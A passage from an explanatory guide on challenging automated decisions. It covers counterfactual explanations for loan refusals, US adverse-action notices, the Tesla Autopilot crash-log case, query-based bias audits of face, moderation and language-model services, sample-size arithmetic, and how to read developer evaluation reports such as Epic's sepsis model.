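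It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the parts that lawmakers postponed. But they postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which take effect for credit scoring and the other listed uses on 2 December 2027. An applicant refused credit in December 2026 can invoke Article 86, but the lender can reply that its system does not yet count as high-risk. Until a court or the Commission settles this, it is safer to rely on the GDPR where it applies and cite Article 86 as well.

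### Computing a counterfactual explanation

A lender that follows paragraph 62 needs a program that searches for a changed application which the model would approve. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* framed this as a minimisation. The program looks for altered inputs x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ·(f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the model, t is the target score and d is the distance between the real and altered inputs. The squared term is large when the altered application's score is far from t. The program raises λ (lambda) until the score is close enough to t. To compute d, it divides the change in each input by that input's typical spread among applicants, which makes dollars comparable with years, then adds up the results.

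With a large network, the program follows gradients towards the target or tries many candidates. A network with one unit needs only arithmetic. Suppose its inputs are monthly income and total debt, both in thousands of dollars, and age:

z = 0.934 + 0.5·income − 0.1·debt − 0.017·age

The record gives an income of 2.4, a debt of 8 and an age of 62. Then z = 0.934 + 1.2 − 0.8 − 1.054 = 0.28, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.28)) = 0.57. A score of 0.60 requires z = 0.405, so the applicant is about 0.125 short. Any one of three changes would close the gap:

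- $260 more income a month, which adds 0.130
- $1,260 less debt, which adds 0.126
- an age of 54, which adds 0.136

If the typical spreads are $800, $3,000 and 10 years, the distances are 0.33, 0.42 and 0.80, and the program reports the change in income. With the same model and applicant but a spread of $5,000 for debt, the distance for debt falls to 0.25 and the program reports the change in debt instead.

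All three statements are true, but, as with Huang and Grote's mortgage applicant, only the one about income would lead this applicant to suspect a recording error. A lender that wants to hide its use of age can set its program never to vary age. The applicant can ask for a counterfactual for every input, which takes the lender almost no extra work once the program exists.

### American refusal notices

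In the United States, a person refused credit usually receives the reasons without a dispute. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report must also name the bureau, disclose any credit score from the report that it used, and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it.

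A lender's adverse-action notice helps the applicant trace where an input came from. It need not include the lender's own threshold, the model version or the full set of inputs, so an applicant with only the notice cannot work out whether correcting an input would have led to approval.

The lender also has some freedom in choosing the reasons, because the official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods. For example, it may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the average applicant earns $3,200 a month, owes $7,000 and is 42, while those who just passed earn $1,800, owe $4,000 and are 59. The table shows how much each input adds to or takes from the applicant's z in each comparison.

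| Input | Against all applicants | Against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.40 | +0.30 |
| Debt | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Age | −0.34 | −0.05 |

The main reason is low income in one comparison and high debt in the other. In the first, age is plainly a principal reason, and the commentary forbids leaving a principal reason out. In the second, the lender could argue that 0.05 is too small to mention. Regulation B does not allow a scoring system to count age against anyone aged 62 or over, so the choice of comparison group could keep an unlawful criterion off the notice.

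Explanation methods can give more varied results for a larger network, because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. An explanation may also misrepresent the network's computation, since some methods explain a simpler model that imitates the network. The applicant should treat the stated reasons as tentative and test them against the recorded inputs.

### The crash log in *Benavides v. Tesla*

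The most prominent case in which people used a log to explain the behaviour of a system containing neural networks is a car crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla there with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car drove through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a couple standing by their parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot uses neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, and other software for tasks such as issuing warnings.

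Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a "collision snapshot", a file of video and sensor data, to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla said it did not have the file. Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the plaintiffs recovered it in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to check its contents. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected because starting the computer could trigger updates that overwrite data. The hacker worked from a forensic copy and found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

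According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, the copy revealed the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The plaintiffs used these details to subpoena the server logs, and Tesla produced the file.

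The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which suggests that the crash was not simply a failure of detection. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, so a warning based on detection alone would have come very late. But the car's map data also marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, and Autopilot stayed on without telling McGee to take over. This fits the plaintiffs' main arguments, which Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) lists as Tesla's failure to confine Autopilot to suitable roads and its weak checks on driver attention. The network's weights would not have helped the plaintiffs prove either argument.

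In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. The log was key evidence but did not settle the case alone. Tesla's lawyer used the same video to argue that McGee would have had time to react if he had watched the road. The years of missing data may also have turned the jury against the company. Electrek accuses Tesla of deliberate deception. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). By July the case was before a federal appeals court, where, according to the Chinese outlet 快科技 (2026), three state attorneys general asked the judges to cancel or reduce the award.

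A challenger can copy two parts of the plaintiffs' method. The first is to preserve the original and examine only a copy. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), an expert named Koopman advises anyone dealing with a serious Tesla crash to "make sure nobody touches the computer" and to document who handles it. The second is to request records using the labels the holder files them under. According to a 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla said it normally indexes snapshots by the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer and by a trip number. A loan applicant can similarly give the application number and the time of the decision, which makes it harder for the lender to say it could not find the record.

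Most challengers will have no second copy of the record. The Tesla plaintiffs had one only because the police had kept a damaged car's computers for five years, and the hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that the same recovery would now fail because Tesla has since tightened access. A lender's record exists only on the lender's systems, so the applicant should ask the lender in the first letter to preserve it.

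## Testing the system through queries

The decision record covers one application on one day. The applicant may also want to know whether the network would have scored a younger person higher, or whether it often refuses self-employed people who would repay. An outsider with query access can investigate both questions without seeing any weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that an auditor estimating a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in a model's average prediction, benefited more from additional queries and computing power than from access to the network's inner layers.

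A sound test has six steps:

1. Choose a claim that queries could refute. "The network is biased" is too vague. "The network scores the same application lower at age 62 than at 45" is specific enough.
2. Build the inputs, and check that the groups differ only in the intended way.
3. Before the first query, write down the measure, the number of queries and the result that would count as evidence.
4. Send the queries and save every input, output and time, with the version number if the system returns one.
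5. Estimate the error rate or the difference.
6. Report it with its margin of error, along with the comparisons that found nothing.

Writing the plan before testing guards against false alarms. An auditor who makes 36 comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect about two false alarms from a system that treats everyone alike. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It works only if the auditor discloses how many comparisons were made, and a plan written in advance makes that number hard to hide.

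### Changing one attribute and holding the rest

Submitting the refused application twice, with an age of 62 and then of 45, can prove that age lowered that applicant's score, but it doesn't show how age affects anyone else. For that, the auditor has to submit many different applications, each with two different ages.

Labour economists have long tested employers by sending out fictitious résumés that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. It used about 6,000 real American job postings, with four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to offer a phone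 interview, answering only "yes" or "no".

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

Only the 1,396 split pairs show the direction of the gap. If names made no difference, each split pair would be as likely to go one way as the other. The auditor would then expect about 698 each way, with a standard deviation of 19 (half the square root of 1,396). The actual count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

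None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. However, the researchers used their own prompt, whereas an employer's product adds its own instructions, filters and thresholds. A rejected candidate could therefore cite these figures as a reason to test the product, but not as proof that it is biased.

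### How many queries a test needs

Suppose an auditor has old applications from borrowers who repaid in full, and suspects that the network approves 60% of the salaried ones but only 50% of the self-employed. The approval rate in a random sample of n people varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate. The variance of the difference between two such rates is the sum of their variances:

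(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/n = 0.49/n

Its square root, 0.7/√n, is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference.

At 95% confidence, the auditor reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large just 5% of the time. The auditor also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of clearing that bar if the true difference really is 10 points. An estimate has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. The true difference therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

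0.10 = 2.80 × 0.7/√n, so √n = 19.6 and n ≈ 385 per group

The number of cases an auditor needs rises quickly as the difference between groups shrinks. The auditor needs about 1,560 cases per group to tell 55% from 50%, but only about 97 per group to detect the larger gap in the earlier example, where the network refused 10% of good salaried borrowers and 25% of good self-employed ones.

A sample large enough to detect a difference may still be too small to measure it precisely. If the auditor observes rates of 60% and 50% with 385 cases in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 to 17 percentage points. The cases must also describe different people. An auditor who submits 385 versions of one application learns a lot about that application but very little about the lender's other customers.

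Pairs need fewer queries because the two applications in a pair differ only in the attribute being tested. Suppose changing the recorded employment type from salaried to self-employed turns an approval into a refusal in 11% of pairs and a refusal into an approval in 1%. The average difference is again 10 points, but the variance per pair is only 0.12 − 0.10² = 0.11. The same calculation gives 2.80² × 0.11 / 0.10², or about 87 pairs, which is 174 queries instead of 770.

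Rare failures call for a different calculation. If a failure strikes one case in 1,000, each random query misses it with a probability of 0.999, and n queries all miss it with a probability of 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,995, or about 3,000

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an auditor needs to run a number of random queries equal to about three divided by the failure rate. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 random queries can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000, but not that it is zero.

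Random queries are wasteful if the failures cluster. Suppose all of them fall among the 1% of applicants who left out a phone number. Within that group, the failure rate is one in ten, and 29 queries give the same 95% chance of finding one. An auditor can look for such clusters by choosing each query based on earlier answers. For example, the auditor might start with an application from a complaint, change one field at a time, and keep the changes that make the result worse.

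An adaptive search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't show how common the failure is. If 40 of 200 chosen queries fail, the 20% failure rate mostly reflects how well the auditor searched. To estimate how common the failure is, the auditor has to draw a fresh random sample of queries.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known query audit, used photographs with known answers to test commercial services that label a face as male or female. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. IBM and Face++ said theirs used deep learning, or neural networks with many layers, while Microsoft mentioned only "advanced statistical algorithms".

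Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so high accuracy on them was weak evidence of accuracy for darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labeled gender using names, titles and appearance, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017, they submitted the portraits to the systems under test, as any paying developer could.

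The last column comes from a follow-up audit that submitted the same portraits on 21 August 2018. The gap is the difference in error rate between the groups each service classified worst and best.

| Service | Error, all faces, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
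| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

The sample was large enough to detect differences of this size. It included about 271 darker-skinned women, so the 95% confidence interval for IBM's 34.7% error rate runs from roughly 29% to 40%. Microsoft's 0.0% error rate is based on about 385 lighter-skinned men, and by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%.

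To test whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the result, Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the 437 South African portraits separately, because these had consistent lighting and poses and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and made no errors on anyone else. Image quality is therefore not the main explanation, although the audit can't show whether the services responded to skin colour itself or to something that goes with it, such as facial shape or hairstyle.

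The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before publication. All three released new versions within seven months of the audit. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades in their announcements and stressed the role of training data. Neither published enough for an outsider to tell which change had reduced the errors.

The follow-up also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. These error rates suggest that public naming pushed the original three companies to act. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved too.

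Better scores on 1,270 portraits do not prove that the gender classification services improved equally for other faces or tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. The rate of false matches was 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Someone whom the police have wrongly matched to a photograph needs this kind of test, because testing a gender classifier does not measure false matches.

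### Five million queries to moderation services

The same design works for text. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial services that score text for hate speech. Websites use such scores to decide which posts to remove. The researchers submitted sentences that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless and compared the labels with each service's results.

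On a collection of mostly indirect hate speech, Google's service was right 62.7% of the time and Perspective, from a Google sister company, 61.6%, but their errors differed. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones, while Google's service missed 35.5% and flagged 39.1%. A user contesting the removal of a harmless post needs the rate at which harmless sentences are flagged, while a target of abuse needs the rate at which hateful ones are missed. Among 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so at least 185 of those flags were wrong.

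Hartmann and colleagues also ran paired tests, replacing a word for a marginalised group with its majority counterpart. On average, words for gay people raised the hate score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a service had misjudged a sentence, they hid one word after another and resubmitted the rest to see which words had driven the score. Identity words such as "gay" and "jews" often pushed harmless sentences over the threshold.

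These results describe the services, but each website that uses one chooses its own threshold and may send borderline posts to a human moderator. A user who contests a removal therefore still needs the website's threshold and their post's score.

### Why hiring audits disagree

Two audits can disagree even when both follow a written plan. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five recent language models. Within each test, the applications differed only in the name. The models rated them from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

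Gao and colleagues also audited one of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, and found that it accepted Black names 1.04 percentage points more often. Sample size may explain much of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs for each model, while Vohra and Ravikiran had each model rate 480 hiring applications, made by combining 12 basic profiles with 40 names.

An audit that finds no disparity should therefore report how large a disparity it could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their medical rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval around the smaller estimate was so wide that, on its own, the result could have been chance. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty against Black names as large as the one an earlier benchmark had reported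 against a minority group. They could not rule out a penalty that large for lending or medicine, so a lender should not cite this audit as proof that such models are fair.

They also caught the kind of mistake that the second step should prevent. In a side experiment with a reworded prompt, applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower, but the schedule had accidentally assigned weaker applications to Black names. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

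The question put to the model can affect the result as much as the sample does. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five language models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions higher average estimates, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Yet most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested gave women more interviews. These findings are compatible, because a model might invite more women and still suggest lower pay for them. A challenger should therefore request the same type of output as the employer did, using the same prompt and format. In rankings, candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places.

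### Unrealistic applicants and unknown answers

A paired test can easily produce an applicant who could not exist. If the auditor changes an age from 62 to 25 and leaves 35 years of employment in place, the network's training data probably included no similar application, and the score may be no guide to how the network scores real 25-year-olds. If the auditor also shortens the employment history, any change in the score may be due to the shorter history rather than the age. Auditors should keep changes small enough to be plausible, or compare real applicants who already differ in age.

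Names pose a similar problem. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, warns that they suggest social class as well as race. Keita and colleagues had changed the wording of the résumés as well as the names, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They separated the two effects in a further experiment on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap. Deleting names wouldn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which the wording of anonymised résumés still revealed demographic identity.

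The other difficulty is knowing the right answer. A lender does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *AgentFairBench*'s experts agreed on the right decision in 92% of lending cases and 88% of hiring cases, but only 67% of emergency cases. Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of supposedly harmless sentences that the services had flagged, and judged between 2% and 13% of them to be hateful, depending on the service.

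Paired tests partly avoid the need to know the right decision. If age should make no difference, two loan applications that differ only in age should get the same decision. But if the decisions differ, the test doesn't show which one is wrong, so it can't prove that the applicant would have repaid.

### When the public version is not the deployed one

Many lenders have a web page that estimates whether a visitor would qualify for a loan. That page may use a simpler model than the one that decides applications, and no credit bureau data, so testing it may not show how the lender decides. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, met a similar problem when they tried to test health advice from consumer chatbots. Researchers can automate queries through a programming interface, but the interface may lack the memory, location signals and safety filters of the version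 that patients use. In the browser version, the team couldn't always reset a session or find out which facts about the user affected the answer.

Versions also change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues audited five moderation services, three of which gave no date for their model. They repeated two of their three experiments about three months later and got consistent results. It takes less work to submit the same 50 or so control cases at the beginning, middle and end of the test. If their scores shift together, the version has probably changed, and the auditor should not pool the results. A language model's output can vary a little even when the version hasn't changed, so the auditor should first send the control cases twice in a row to measure the normal variation.

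Rate limits slow a test more often than they prevent it. Perspective allowed one query a second. At that rate, 3,000 random queries take 50 minutes, and the 48,048 queries behind Gao and colleagues' race comparison would take 13 hours. Hartmann and colleagues needed two weeks of continuous requests to hide words one at a time on the slower services. Price was a smaller obstacle, since Microsoft charged $0.40 per thousand calls.

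### Permission to test

Terms of service often forbid automated queries. Gorijavolu and colleagues note that courts generally treat a breach as a contract matter, but a company can still close the researcher's account, block their internet address or sue. American researchers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced these risks by using services sold to developers. Outsiders can't do this with a lender's internal model, and sending a real lender applications from invented people could amount to fraud.

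*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of generative AI promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and in the public interest, and not to suspend their accounts. A policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

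In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company through which researchers report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to sue over authorised research and to support the researcher if somebody else does. The US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers since 2022, but it may not cover AI research that involves no security flaw, such as a test for racial bias.

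People with bad intentions could claim to be researchers, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who can show that they followed published rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing the protection into the contract between developer and evaluator and limiting it to the agreed scope. The drawback of such strict rules is that an evaluator who notices a problem outside that scope would have to stop or risk losing the protection.

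Another weakness of voluntary promises is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to make them. Permission to query a system is also useless if auditors have no interface for doing so. Gorijavolu and colleagues want platforms to set up access programmes in which independent teams can test the consumer version at scale, with privacy safeguards and logs. A legislature could go further and require lenders to provide a test interface. To be useful, the interface would have to run the same preparation code, model version and threshold as real decisions, and keep them fixed during the test.

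Companies can fairly object that queries leak information. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used query access to copy models and extract training data. Loan applicants could also use an open interface to find out what false income to report to get approved. Capping queries and limiting access to approved auditors would reduce both risks, but the cap has to allow enough queries to test the claim in question. With 1,000 queries, an auditor could compare two groups of 385, but would have only a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one case in 1,000. The lender could also connect a different model to the interface, and an auditor can't rule this out through queries alone.

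For a single dispute, a court or regulator could take the simpler step of ordering the lender to run test applications written by the challenger, such as the 87 pairs above, on the model version named in the decision record while experts from both sides watch. The lender should have to preserve that version before it sees the applications, because it can tell from them what the challenger suspects.

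## Reading the developer's evaluation results

By the time someone contests a loan refusal, the lender has usually tested its network on more cases than a challenger could submit. A full report of those tests can settle an allegation about error rates without anyone having to query the network. But outsiders often get only one number, such as "92.5% accurate", which settles very little.

### What an overall accuracy figure hides

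Suppose the lender tested its network on 10,000 past borrowers. The network correctly classified 95% of the 9,000 salaried borrowers and 70% of the 1,000 self-employed borrowers. It made 450 + 300 = 750 errors, so its overall accuracy is 92.5%. Self-employed borrowers are 10% of the sample and account for 40% of the errors, but there are too few of them to lower the overall accuracy much.

Separating the two kinds of error reveals more.

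| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 7,200 | 600 |
| Of these, the network would refuse | 180 (2.5%) | 240 (40%) |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 1,800 | 400 |
| Of these, the network would approve | 270 (15%) | 60 (15%) |

Bad loans cost the lender money, so its staff might report only the rate of wrong approvals. That rate looks even-handed because it is 15% for both self-employed and salaried borrowers, but the network would refuse good self-employed borrowers 16 times as often as good salaried ones.

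Reports usually call the two kinds of error false positives and false negatives. In lending, a "positive" can mean a predicted default or a predicted repayment, so a challenger should check which one the report means before quoting either rate.

### What a usable report contains

| Item | What the lender should state | What the challenger can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test population | Who the borrowers were, where and when they applied | Whether the results cover people like the applicant |
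| Source of the true answers | What counted as repayment, and who recorded it | Whether the test repeats a mistake in the training label |
| Threshold | The score that separated approval from refusal in the test | Whether the lender refuses more people in practice |
| Errors of both kinds, by group | Wrong refusals and wrong approvals, with counts | Which group bears the errors |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for each rate | Whether a difference could be chance |
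| Model version | The same identifier that appears in decision records | Whether the results describe the model that decided |
| Excluded cases | How many, from which groups, and why | Whether the lender left out the hard cases |

If the lender tested the model at a threshold of 0.50 but decides at 0.60, the report counts everyone who scored between the two as approved. It therefore leaves out any wrong refusals in that band, which would include a wrong refusal of the applicant who scored 0.57.

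The margin of error matters most for small groups. The 95% interval around the 40% runs from about 36% to 44% with 600 good self-employed borrowers, but from roughly 19% to 61% with only 20.

### How honest results mislead

A developer typically sets aside part of its data for testing, so the test borrowers resemble the training borrowers. The one-unit network trained on the first region's records approves salaried applicants and refuses self-employed ones. Tested on equal numbers of other salaried and self-employed borrowers from that region, it is right for 80% of the salaried and 50% of the self-employed, or 65% overall. In the second region, where the two groups' repayment rates are swapped, it is right for 50% and 20%, or 35% overall, which is worse than a coin toss. Each figure is accurate for its own region. A test can overstate accuracy if the same borrower appears in both the training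 and the test data, because a large network can memorise individual examples.

Accurate evaluation results can also become outdated. If a lender tests its network on borrowers from a boom and uses it in a recession, the error rates it reported no longer describe its decisions.

Results for a model alone can also differ widely from results for the whole procedure. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) cites figures from a Medicare pilot in which AI tools screen requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Someone who is refused treatment needs to know whether an error rate describes the AI alone or the whole procedure.

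### Epic's sepsis model

A well-known case of a developer's figures failing an outside test comes from American hospitals. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, offered a model that rescores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, not a neural network in the usual sense. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built it with data from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

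In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test on its own hospital's patients. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) gives the cohort as 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
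|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Its overall accuracy was 80%. A program that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate, because most patients did not develop sepsis, but it would have missed every case.

Medical researchers prefer the AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold or on how common the disease is. For a sepsis model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic, the tool's developer, had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

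The explanation offered for the gap is mostly about how each team determined which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so an alert could count as a correct prediction even if a doctor had already begun treating the patient. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and discarded scores that came after the clinician had acted.

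Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. That is probably fair, but a hospital buys such a tool to learn about sepsis before its doctors notice it, and only the lower figure measures how well the tool does that.

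Later tests of the same version gave very different results from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

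### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Hospitals adjust it to their own past patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. This time the results supported the developer's figures, with measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. On the same patients, the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84.

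Even so, the AUROC alone does not show a hospital which alert threshold to use or what share of its alerts will be correct. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that used 37 without testing it could miss far more cases than it expected. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

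Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so only 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients got a usable warning. The paper is a good example of a usable report because it gives the numbers needed for this calculation.

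A sepsis model's measured performance still depends on which definition of sepsis it is tested against, so a vendor could truthfully advertise different results for the same model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version in a Massachusetts hospital group and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. On the same 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance.

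A model also scores higher when its test population includes many easy cases. About 68% of the encounters in that study were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the model's apparent skill came from distinguishing patients who were well enough to go home from those who were seriously ill. A lender could raise its model's score in the same way by adding thousands of clearly creditworthy applicants to the test data.

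Running the model silently also prevented its alerts from affecting the outcomes used to score it. Clinicians who see an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that the research definition counts as signs of suspected infection, which makes the alert more likely to be scored as correct. Wong and colleagues tested a live system and acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates at their sites did not rise after the new version arrived.

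The researchers needed scores, times and outcomes for these tests, but not access to the model's inner workings. They would need the same data to test a neural network.

Hospitals in the United States will soon lose one source of developers' evaluation results. Since January 2025, certified health-record software has had to give its users 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers, including the training data, the validation and the known limits. In October 2026 the federal health IT office, ONC, removed this requirement, effective 28 December. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for other rules. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that developers will no longer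 face certification audits of how they monitor a model's performance over time.

Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, which is a good answer to the first reason for it. Patients were never intended recipients. From January, a patient harmed by a missed alert can get these facts from the hospital only if the hospital obtained them, perhaps by requiring them in its contract with the developer.

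### Amsterdam's Smart Check

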